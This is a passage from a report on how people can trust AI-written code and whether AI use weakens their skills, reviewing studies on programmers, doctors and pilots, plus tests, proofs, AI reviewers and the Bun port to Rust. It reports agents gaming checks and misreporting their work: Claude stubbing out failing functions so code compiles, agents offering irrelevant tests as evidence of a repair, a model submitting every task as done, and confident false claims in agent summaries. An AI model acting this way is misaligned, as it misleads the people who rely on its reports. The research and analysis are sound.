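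Engineering bodies have applied the same principle to AI. The American Society of Civil Engineers says AI can't be accountable for a project or replace a professional engineer's judgment. NSPE's ethics board considered the case of an engineer who used AI-assisted drafting software and gave the resulting plans only a cursory review. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked some safety features. The board concluded that the engineer had acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge, though it did not object to the software.

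This makes clear who is accountable for the plans, but doesn't give the engineer a way to find every fault. Zou and colleagues conclude that professionals still need to verify both the initial model and how it responds to changes, so a signing engineer could start with those two checks. For a complex assembly, they could use up much of the time the AI saved.

Many CAD models don't need a licensed engineer's seal, because most states exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer from the licensing requirement. A company can usually sell a gripper, for example, without one. It may be liable if the product is defective, but it largely decides who checks the model and how thoroughly.

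## Does working with AI weaken the skill that checking requires?

Critics of AI at work often conflate three claims: that beginners who work with AI never learn to check AI-made designs or code, that experienced people lose that skill, and that companies stop training new experts. Each could be true without the others. For example, a programmer with twenty years' experience might lose nothing by using agents, while her company hires nobody who could eventually replace her.

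### Do beginners learn less with AI?

The most direct test with programmers is an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 participants had to learn Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that lets a Python program do several things at once. The participants were mostly professional or freelance programmers, and more than half had been coding for seven years or longer. They used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio.

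Shen and Tamkin randomly chose half of the participants to work with a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions on request. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other parts of the program run. They then took a quiz, without AI, that tested whether they understood Trio's concepts and could read and find errors in code that used it.

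The group with AI scored 50% on average, and the group without it scored 67%. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore one from the group with it about 70% of the time. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes on their requests to it. However, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

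The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the code-reading ones. The typical participant ran into three errors during the tasks without AI and one with it. Some errors, such as calling a function without waiting for its result, forced people to work out how Trio behaves. Learning with AI may therefore harm people's ability to diagnose and repair code more than their ability to read it, which code review requires. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, and the quiz had only 14 questions.

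They also watched screen recordings of the people with AI and sorted 24 of them into six patterns of use:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
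| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the 67% for the group without AI, but this is weak evidence that asking for explanations protects learning. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the scores may partly reflect what they already knew. Someone who knew a similar library could ask good questions about concepts, while someone who was lost might paste in one error message after another. The 86% is also the average of only two people. Finally, the comparison is unfair because it sets the better-scoring half of one group against the whole of the other, and the better half of the people without AI presumably scored well above 67%.

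The experiment lasted about an hour and the quiz followed immediately, so the results don't show what participants would have remembered a month later or learned by using Trio at work. Participants received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to learn the library well. They also used a chatbot, which they had to ask for help, rather than a coding agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because agents require less participation, but they did not test one.

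### Does it matter who does the thinking?

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, measured people's skill before and after they had access to AI. Their 124 participants solved puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. Everyone worked alone at first. For the next 20 minutes, two of the three groups could give up a small part of their score for help from a simulated AI, which revealed the position of one object per request and was always right. Everyone then worked alone again.

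The researchers counted how many objects people placed correctly per minute. Between the first and last phases, this rate rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, by 1.66 where help was expensive and by 1.32 where it was cheap. All three groups learned, but those with cheap help seem to have learned less. The evidence is weak, since the difference between cheap help and no help passed only a lenient statistical test. In the last phase the groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had none.

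The share of time people spent working on a puzzle before asking for help predicted how much they improved, but how often they asked did not. Here too, people chose their own approach. Wu and colleagues also found that people did worse without AI than their performance with it suggested. A manager who judges a junior programmer by code produced with an agent could therefore overestimate the programmer's own ability.

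*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a similar problem on a larger scale. AI companies' records of millions of conversations show what people ask for and receive, but not whether they could later do the task alone. Learning experiments measure that, but usually with fewer than about a thousand people. Fan calls this the stock–formation gap, because the large data sets mostly show people using skills they already have (the stock), not forming new ones. A better study would test people without AI before and after a period of using it, wait before the final test, and include unfamiliar problems. It would also randomly assign people to an AI that gives answers, hints or feedback.

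In the experiments that Fan reviews, students who had used AI sometimes did worse on later tests without it and sometimes did better. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment with about a thousand school students, an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot raised marks on mathematics practice by 48% but lowered marks on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice marks by 127% and did not detectably lower exam marks. Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test after 45 days, and those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others. But in an experiment with 211 students by Contractor and Reyes, those with access to AI did better on a test without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The students who had asked for explanations gained most, while those who had used the AI to generate text lost their advantage when they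 no longer had access to it.

None of these studies followed programmers for long. Yao (2026) covered a longer period in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, using records from 2018 to 2025 for 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao inferred AI use from how people practised. Someone who submits AI-written solutions should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem, and make fewer quick retries after a failure.

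Among users with no link to the major in-person contests, those with more AI-like practice improved more slowly. One standard deviation more of AI-like practice was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of about 300. There was no clear relationship among users who had reached the finals of those contests.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) tests unaided skill, because university teams of three compete in person and without AI. Among finalists who had started entering rated contests since mid-2021, a larger shift towards AI-like practice went with higher team scores. A shift of one standard deviation went with about 0.16 more solved problems for these recent entrants than the same shift did for people who had started before 2019, which is a small difference given that recent entrants' teams solved 4.8 on average. The relationship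 among recent entrants alone narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it is based on only 67 people.

Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds explain both results. People who let AI do their practice for them rarely qualify, so the finalists who use AI are mostly those who still practise. If so, the finals show that people can become very good programmers while using AI, but not that AI would help a typical beginner.

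The pattern may have nothing to do with AI, however. People who joined between 2019 and mid-2021, before GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT came out, solved about as many problems at the first attempt as later entrants did at the same stage of their careers. The difference between recent entrants and those from before 2019 was also largest on fairly hard problems, although AI should have helped most with solving easy ones at the first attempt.

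### Do experienced people lose the skill?

No published test seems to measure how well experienced programmers find and repair faults before and after a long period of working with AI. Most of the evidence is self-reports, such as the Anthropic employee's. People who feel lost in an outage may have become less familiar with particular systems without becoming worse programmers. Shen and Tamkin's participants were mostly experienced, but the experiment measured how well they learned something new, not whether they had forgotten anything.

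Yao's data bear a little more directly on this question. Among Codeforces users who had entered rated contests before 2019, those whose practice was more AI-like did not improve significantly more slowly. This is only weakly reassuring, because AI use is inferred and people could also have used AI in the online contests that determine their ratings.

Yao cites studies of other professions, and their results are mixed. At an accounting firm, reliance on automated software eroded accountants' expertise in tasks they were still accountable for. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI later did better without it than senior lawyers who had not used it. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of their scores were either poor or good. When a call centre's AI assistant went down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had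 before they got it.

The closest thing to a direct measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors in Poland had performed without AI. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before their four centres introduced an AI tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the procedures studied. In the three months afterwards, when they were using AI for some patients, the rate in procedures without AI fell to 22.4%.

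The fall is large, but the doctors were not randomly assigned to the two conditions. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, therefore treats the result as a signal that needs further testing. The patients or the doctors' workload could also have changed between the two periods. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that the fall was greater at centres that had started with higher detection rates. Doctors at those centres may have had more skill to lose, but a centre whose initial rate was high partly by luck would also tend to have a lower rate later.

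Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than ability. Scientific American reports that the researchers think continuous exposure to such tools can make clinicians less motivated and focused. A loss of focus would still matter to a patient whose doctor is working without AI, but it would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

A newer trial in Norway tested whether a loss remains after doctors stop using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth, not necessarily an adenoma) of at least 5 mm:

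| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients where these mattered. The trial therefore provides no evidence of lasting harm, but it can't rule out a moderate loss, such as a fall from 28.3% to about 23% among the experienced doctors. AI made no clear difference to these doctors' detection rate while they were using it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

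Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. A loss of skill might therefore fade once people work without AI again. The Polish situation is more relevant to software, because a programmer who works with agents every day and has to take over when they fail does not get several months without AI to recover first.

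A loss of unaided skill may be worth accepting if people and AI together do better than people alone. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre described this side of the argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified". In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of colonoscopies with AI and 40.4% without it. But an average gain doesn't help when the AI is unavailable or has missed something.

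### Are companies still training new experts?

Companies that hire fewer beginners could run short of people who can check AI's work, even if individuals keep their skills. Junior programmers have traditionally learned by fixing small bugs and adding simple features, which agents can now do. Fan cites economic models in which automating these tasks removes the work through which beginners pick up knowledge that is hard to write down. Companies also have a reason to leave training to others, because a company that trains a beginner pays for the early mistakes and may then lose the expert to a competitor.

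Something similar has happened in surgery. According to research by Beane that Yao describes, robotic equipment put the expert surgeon in control of the whole procedure, so surgeons needed less help from their trainees. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and only some trainees found other ways to practise. Trainees can lose practice this way without being dismissed, and so could a junior programmer who spends her time approving an agent's changes.

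The main evidence on hiring comes from US employment records. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, an August update of their "Canaries" research at Stanford, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find that AI had displaced workers in general. Fan also cites research by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger in which companies that adopted AI hired fewer junior workers.

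The gap may have causes other than AI. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, including programming, are also easy to do from home. Remote work makes it harder for beginners to learn by watching colleagues and asking quick questions, so companies whose experienced staff work from home may prefer to hire people who need little training. Young workers would then lose ground in exposed jobs even if AI had no effect on hiring. Researchers could test this by comparing jobs that are equally easy to do remotely but differ in their exposure to AI. If the gap disappeared, remote work would be the better explanation. Turbulence at technology companies between 2022 and 2025 could also have affected beginners more than established staff.

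Employment figures don't measure training either. A company could hire fewer beginners and train each of them better, or hire as many as before and teach them nothing about finding faults. But if fewer beginners do become experts, companies will notice late. As an invented example, suppose a company has 100 people who can check AI's work and loses eight of them each year. It hires ten beginners a year, and eight of those reach the required level after five years, so the total stays the same. If the company hires 19% fewer beginners, only about 6.5 a year will reach that level. The total stays at 100 for the first five years, then falls to about 92 after ten. Beginners hired at that point will need another five years to learn.

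Whether 92 is too few depends on how much checking people still have to do. The company may need fewer experts if AI checkers improve, or more if agents keep producing more code.

### What helps people keep the skill?

People seem to learn more when they use AI to understand the work than when they use it to finish it. The best evidence comes from the school mathematics experiment, because Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned students to get either hints or a chatbot that would give full solutions. The patterns of use that Shen and Tamkin found and the results of Contractor and Reyes also fit this, but people in both studies chose whether to ask for explanations. Asking also doesn't help much if the explanation is incomplete, as some of the comments were in Kaufman and Murali's experiment.

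AI companies already offer modes meant for learners, including a study mode in ChatGPT and a learning mode in Claude Code. Fan found no evaluation published by mid-2026 of whether any of these modes improves learning. Giving learners too little help can also fail. In a semester-long experiment by Alsaiari and colleagues, students who received only questions to reflect on were much less likely to revise their work than students who received direct instructions. Combining the two worked best.

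Practice without AI is the most obvious remedy for skills that fade through disuse, and Bainbridge recommended the equivalent for plant operators. The evidence for it in programming is indirect. People who spent more of their time working alone improved more at Wu's logic puzzles, and programmers learned more about Trio without an assistant. But nobody seems to have randomly assigned experienced programmers to practice regularly without AI and then tested how well they handled a fault.

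Engineers can get such practice without giving up AI for whole projects. For example, an engineer could write down her own diagnosis of an outage before reading the agent's, and then compare the two. Research on medical diagnosis that Yao cites also suggests that learners should try first and consult the AI afterwards. This takes extra time, which a company would have to protect when its engineers are already behind with reviews.

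Occasional tests without AI would at least show a company which workers it can rely on. Yao recommends them for training and hiring because work done with AI can hide how much a person has learned. But tests don't teach the skill unless people practise for them.

Airlines have the longest experience of this problem, since autopilots fly most of a typical flight. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert in response to an increase in handling errors. It warned that continuous use of automation does not reinforce pilots' manual flying skills, and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable and to include manual flying in their training. The alert did not test whether such practice works.

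In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation to test which skills fade. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. The researchers suggest that pilots keep these mental skills better if they stay actively engaged while supervising the automation.

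If programmers are similar, occasionally typing code by hand would preserve the wrong skill. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who retyped the AI's code scored no better on the quiz than people who pasted it. A more useful exercise would be to give engineers a faulty program to diagnose without AI.

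## What can justify confidence in something one did not build?

Even people skilled at diagnosing faults can't read everything that agents write. They have to base their confidence on something else, as they already do with lifts and medicines. For AI-built artefacts, the main candidates are tests, formal proof, AI reviewers, the agent's own account of its work and the way a team organises its checking. Each can justify confidence in some properties of the artefact, and each leaves people with different work to do.

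### How much can passing tests establish?

Suppose the shop's checkout gets a share *p* of all orders wrong, and somebody tries *n* independent orders chosen to represent what customers buy. The chance that every one of them comes out right is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1% and *n* is 300, this is about 4.9%. A tester who sees 300 correct orders in a row can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other numbers of trials there is a shortcut called the rule of three, which applies when nothing has failed:

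upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that fewer than 1 order in 10,000 goes wrong, the tester needs about 30,000 correct orders. One failure in 300 orders raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. If the agent then changes the program to correct that failure, the old results no longer count in full, because they came from a different program.

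The rule also requires the trials to be independent and representative, and software tests are often neither. Running the same order 300 times adds almost nothing to running it once. Suppose one order in 200 combines the sale with a voucher, the combination that makes the coat cost $72. A random sample of 300 orders has a 22% chance of containing no such order. The tester would then correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 1%, but a shop with 10,000 orders a month would still overcharge about 50 customers each month.

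Someone who knows that both offers can apply to the same order would find this fault with a single test order. Testing therefore mostly requires knowing how people will use the artefact and what the correct result is. Programming skill helps testers run the tests quickly, but it helps much less with choosing them.

### Tests that reject good work or miss the point

A test can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that developers of AI models have used to compare coding agents. Each problem has tests to decide whether an agent has solved it. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set.

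The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a pass could partly reflect memory. Since OpenAI picked problems that models tended to fail, it was likely to find tests that are too strict. Tests that are too lenient would mostly be among the problems that models passed.

AI-written tests can also be wrong. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, studied the development of a 21,000-line program for which Claude wrote all the code and tests. In 15 of the 105 instances he could reconstruct of Claude writing code and then running tests, a test exposed a real mistake, which Claude corrected before saving the work. The program was wrong in only four of the 15, and the new test was wrong in eight. In the other three, Claude had forgotten to update older tests after a correct change. These figures include only mistakes that a test exposed, so they don't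 measure how many remained.

Other tests are correct but have nothing to do with the fault. If an agent has to repair the price of the $72 coat, it might check that the checkout page loads and shows a positive total. This check passes after the repair, but it would also have passed before. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured how common such checks are. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, repair 110 real bugs several times each. They then repeated the agent's checks on the original faulty program and on the repair that the project's own developers had made. Of the checks that had passed for the agent, 2,548 gave comparable results:

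| On the faulty program | On the developers' repair | What the check is worth | Share of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | It detects the bug | 39.5% |
| Fails | Fails | It detects the bug but would reject a correct repair | 14.5% |
| Passes | Passes | It has no bearing on the bug | 44.8% |
| Passes | Fails | It favours the faulty program | 1.2% |

The last two rows account for 46% of the passing checks. Most runs included at least one useful check, but in 23.8% of the runs without special feedback, the agent submitted a repair supported only by checks from those two rows. Such checks can show that the agent hasn't broken something else, but they aren't evidence that it has repaired the fault.

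People can apply the same method without reading the program. Before accepting a repair, they can run the new test on the old version, where it should fail. Xu and Wu gave the agent the result of this check automatically. The share of runs with no relevant evidence fell to 13.6%, compared with 21.4% when the agent received only a general reminder to consider whether its checks were relevant.

The agent solved about 66% of the problems with or without the feedback. But good evidence does help distinguish successful repairs from failed ones. Given one of each, a statistical model that used only basic facts about the task picked the successful one 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing. With information about the agent's evidence, it was right 69% of the time. So a reviewer can use relevant tests to decide where to look first, though 69% is too low to replace the review.

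### The Bun port: a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a toolkit for running and building programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and users download it more than 22 million times a month. Its developers wrote most of it in a language called Zig. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate the 535,496 lines of Zig into another language, Rust. This took 11 days and added just over a million lines, which would take 280 hours to read at one line per second.

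*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer could supervise the translation. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so he has an interest in the result. He spent about three hours with Claude writing translation rules, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at a time, and two other copies reviewed each change.

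Bun already had a large test suite, with 60,624 tests and about 1.39 million assertions on Linux. Because the developers had written the tests in a third language, the same tests could run on both the old program and the new one. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all the systems Bun supports, after confirming that the tests were really running. He also read a lot of the code side by side with the original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two.

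By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, meaning things that worked before the port but not after it. Sumner reports that the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line both checked a result and did necessary work. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent runs only in the version that developers use for testing. The released version therefore skipped the work, which broke live page updates for some projects.

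In another case, an agent wrote 64 as a temporary value where the original used 2,048, and nobody replaced it. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A comment next to the number described it as a stand-in, so a person or a program searching for unfinished work might have found it.

The 1.39 million correct assertions don't justify the failure rate of about two in a million that the rule of three would give, because they cover behaviour that the developers had thought to test and aren't a random sample of what users do. The agents also kept changing the code until the assertions passed, so a pass is a poor guide to behaviour that no test covers.

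Kelley (2026), who created Zig and so isn't neutral either, raises a related objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*. He asks why anyone should expect a test suite that missed so many bugs in the old code to catch those in a million new lines. Part of the answer is that testing a port is easier, because the tests only have to show that the new program behaves like the old one, and bugs carried over from the old code are not translation failures. But Kelley is right about behaviour the tests don't cover, which is where the 19 regressions were. He goes too far in calling the code unreviewed, since AI reviewers examined all of it and Sumner read some.

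The two also disagree about whether the team was already fuzzing Bun, which means feeding it huge numbers of random inputs to make it fail. Sumner writes that the team was doing this around the clock, while Kelley writes that the team told him it wasn't fuzzing anything. An outsider who can't settle this needs evidence that doesn't come from the developer. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, provides some. It tested the Rust version on a known fault that made memory use grow without limit. The old version exceeded 900 megabytes after about 96 repetitions, while the new one completed 4,096 and peaked at roughly 118 megabytes.

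The team also released the port in stages. It first offered a trial version to users who wanted one, and in June Anthropic began shipping the Rust code inside Claude Code. The developer Willison (2026) confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy of Claude Code. The first regular release of the port followed on 20 August (jarred, ciro and colleagues, *Bun 1.4*, 2026).

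The record since then is hard to interpret. Bun lists 202 fixed issues for version 1.4.1, but an issue can be an old bug, a fault in a new feature or a mistake in the translation. The next version fixed a fault that prevented some programs from loading. Bun says 1.4.1 introduced that fault, months after the translation.

In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks other companies could repeat the process if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and an extremely robust test suite. Bun had both because people had spent about five years building the original program, which also worked and served as the specification. The shop's owner has none of these. When she asks for a new checkout, she has no older one whose prices are known to be right.

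Matching an older program is also a limited achievement, because the original can change. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, as saying that its developers had made more than 200 corrections in a little over three weeks, and that none of several Rust copies of curl contained them. Somebody has to understand a copy well enough to keep it up to date.

### What does a formal proof prove?

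Tests cover the cases that somebody tries, while a formal proof covers every case that a specification describes. Take a function that finds the largest number in a list. A person might specify it with two conditions:

1. The result is at least as large as every number in the list.
2. The result is one of the numbers in the list.

The function stores the first number, goes through the rest, and replaces the stored number whenever it reaches a larger one. For the list 3, 9, 4, it stores 3, replaces it with 9, and keeps 9 when it reaches 4.

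One can prove the function correct by finding an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout. Here the invariant is that the remembered number is one of those read so far and is at least as large as all of them. This is true after the first number, because only one has been read. It stays true each time the function reads another number, because the function keeps the larger of the new number and the remembered one. When the list ends, the function has read every number, so the remembered number is the largest in the list. The proof works for lists of any length that contain at least one number.

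As in the Djinnlang experiment, an AI can write both the function and the proof, and a separate program then checks the proof. If the program accepts the proof, people can know that the function meets the two conditions without reading the function, even if the AI is unreliable, but they do have to read the conditions.

Suppose the person had forgotten the second condition. A function that ignores minus signs and adds up all the numbers would return 16 for the list 3, 9, 4. This is at least as large as every number in the list, so the proof would be valid and the function useless. The shop could make the same mistake by specifying only that a customer never pays more than the list price or less than zero. An AI could prove that about a checkout that charges $72. The specification has to contain the pricing rule itself:

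total = price × (1 − sale rate) − voucher.

The specification would also need a rule for a $10 voucher used on a $5 scarf, which gives a negative total, and only the shop can decide that rule. A proof assumes some things without checking them, such as that the computer works and that other programs behave as described. It covers speed or secrecy only if the specification does.

Ordinary companies rarely have complete specifications, but more of them can use automatic guarantees of narrower properties. The Rust compiler, for example, rejects ordinary code that would use a piece of memory after giving it up, a common cause of crashes and security flaws. During the Bun port, it reported about 16,000 errors of all kinds, which agents had to resolve before the program could run. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler leaves some of these checks to the programmer.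 Reviewers can concentrate on those sections, though they still total roughly 27,000 lines.

The compiler can guarantee that a program is free of certain errors, but not that it does its job. When Sumner asked for all parts of Bun to compile, Claude began replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compile. Sumner had to notice this and change the reviewers' instructions.

### How good are AI reviewers?

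Few reports on AI reviewers give both a detection rate and a false alarm rate, which is the share of sound work the reviewers wrongly reject. The tests of AI reviewers described earlier gave mixed results.

Users' impressions vary even more. In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026) writes that some teams credit AI reviewers with catching over 95% of bugs, while some developers dismiss AI reviewers' comments as "text noise". The 95% figure is not a measured detection rate, because a team can't calculate one without knowing how many bugs were missed.

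Xu and Wu's results give one measure of false alarms, though for tests that an agent wrote or chose, not for reviewers. Of the tests that detected the bug, 27% would have rejected the developers' own repair because they depended on details of the agent's solution. A team that used these tests to judge other people's repairs would reject some correct work.

Bun's AI reviewers show how to make a review more independent of the author. Each reviewer saw the proposed change but none of the author's reasoning, and was told to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewer found that a function passed a piece of memory to an outside library and then released it before the library was done with it. The code had compiled without errors because the compiler couldn't check what the library would do with the memory.

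Sumner gives examples of faults the reviewers caught, but doesn't say how many false alarms they raised or how many faults they missed. The 19 regressions got past both the reviewers and the tests. Authors and reviewers were all copies of Claude, so hiding the author's reasoning from the reviewers removes one reason for them to agree, but not the blind spots they share.

How a team combines AI reviewers with people matters as much as how good each of them is. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 70% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound changes, while a person catches 60% and wrongly flags 5%. If their mistakes are independent, the results are as follows:

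| Who can stop a change | Faults stopped | Sound changes stopped |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 70% | 10% |
| Person only | 60% | 5% |
| Either of them | 88% | 14.5% |
| The person, but only after the AI has flagged it | 42% | 0.5% |

The last arrangement saves people the most time and produces few false alarms. But it lets through more faults than either reviewer would alone, because the person never sees the faults the AI misses and wrongly dismisses some of those it finds. A company that has people check only what an AI reviewer flags should also give them a random sample of unflagged changes, which would at least show how much the AI misses.

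Showing people the AI's comments before they look at the code doesn't produce the 88% either, because the comments influence where they look, as they did for the developers in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. People working with an AI reviewer need to be able to judge its objections on their merits and to check the code it didn't object to.

### Can people rely on what an agent reports about its own work?

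An agent usually finishes with a summary of what it changed, why the fault occurred and which tests passed. People who don't read the code may read only this. Leith checked such statements for his Claude-written program, which recovers the data formats used by Apple's software. He divided Claude's replies to 678 instructions into separate statements and had two AI models from different companies compare about 3,900 of them with the code, its history and the records of the work. A person checked 400 of the verdicts and agreed with most. The figures below are from one of the two models, and the other's were similar:

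| Type of statement | Example | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A single fact | All 1,174 tests passed | 94.3% |
| How existing code works | This step runs when a field has a certain label | 91.1% |
| The cause of a problem | The search ran past the end of the function | 89.3% |
| A proposed correction | Raising this limit will recover the missing values | 79.4% |

The last figure looks worse than it is, because it counts every proposal that the user didn't adopt as inaccurate, whatever the reason. Without those, 93.4% of the proposals were accurate.

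Even 94% is less reassuring when a reply contains several statements. If each of four statements has a 94.3% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.943⁴ ≈ 21%.

This is close to what Leith found. Leaving proposals aside, between one in four and one in five replies contained at least one error.

The wrong statements could sound as specific as the right ones. When the user couldn't find a file, Claude explained that it was in a separate area that only Claude's tools could reach. Claude soon ran the same command there and got the same error. The file had never existed, because every attempt to create it had failed. The Replit agent's claim that nobody could restore Lemkin's database was a more alarming example of the same problem.

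Leith's study covers one user working on one unusual program with one family of models. The work took several weeks, and the user questioned the models' answers. The exact rates may not apply elsewhere, but they are a reason to treat a diagnosis with more caution than a test count.

An agent's decision that it has finished is weaker evidence still. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes an evaluation of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every attempt, but an outside check found that it had solved only 44%. Because it always submitted, users could not use its submissions to distinguish solved tasks from unsolved ones. Jarmak recommends treating an agent's own report as enough to send work for checking, but never enough to mark it as complete.

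People can get more out of a report by asking for checks they can repeat. "The tests pass" becomes useful if the agent supplies the test command and a colleague or another program runs it on a clean copy. A claim about the cause of a fault should predict something, such as the price of a coat in a 30% sale, which the shop's owner could check without help.

### Which working arrangements help?

Teams can also change who checks what, and when. There are plenty of proposals for this, but much less evidence:

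| Arrangement | Reason for it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes | Reviewers have less to understand at once | They tend to find a larger share of defects in small changes; few tests with agents' work |
| Labels that show what AI wrote | Reviewers can look for AI's typical errors | Tested: no measurable effect in two large experiments, longer reading in a third, slightly better repair in one small one |
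| Rotating reviewers | A newcomer is less used to approving an agent's work | Proposed; apparently untested |
| Planted errors | They keep reviewers alert and measure what they miss | Researchers use them to measure detection; apparently untested as a routine in code review |
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | The AI can't direct the reviewer's attention | Indirect: AI comments do steer reviewers |
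| Staged release with rollback | A fault reaches few users before someone reverses it | Common practice, and used for Bun; no controlled comparison with AI-written code |

Keeping changes small has the strongest case among the untested proposals, but it takes discipline because an agent can produce a large change as easily as a small one. Osmani reports that the maintainers of OCaml, a programming language, rejected a 13,000-line AI-written pull request because nobody had time to review it, though the code wasn't necessarily bad. Splitting such a change into 50 pieces would help only if each piece made sense on its own. Otherwise, the discount error could be in one piece and the refund page that depends on it in another.

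Osmani also wants authors to state with each pull request what it is for, how they know it works, how risky it is, which parts an AI wrote, and where they want a person to look. He argues that authors who can't answer these questions don't understand their own change. This seems sensible, but he offers no test of it, and an agent could write fluent answers too. The label experiments suggest that stating the AI's role won't help reviewers much by itself. Stating the AI's role may be more useful months later, to someone who needs to know whether an odd line was deliberate.

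Yu and colleagues found that approvals rose as people reviewed more of an agent's work. Rotating reviewers addresses this, but a newcomer knows less about the program, and the Vendetect case suggests how much that knowledge can matter. A team could keep one reviewer who knows the code and rotate a second.

Planting errors helps a team measure how well reviewers detect faults when typical work contains too few to give a reliable rate. Jarmak gives the example of testing an AI checker on 100 typical items, only two of which are faulty. Missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points, whereas with 40 faulty items a single miss changes it by 2.5. The same applies to testing people, and the team also learns whether reviewers were confident about the faults they missed. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, though, because a reviewer who becomes good at finding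 reversed comparisons may still overlook a missing pricing rule. The team must also remove all the planted faults before release.

A reviewer could judge first by writing down what the change should do and which cases worry them before opening the AI's review. In the example with the two checkers, this would bring the pair closer to the 88% possible with independent judgments. Writing this down takes time, so a team would probably reserve it for risky changes.

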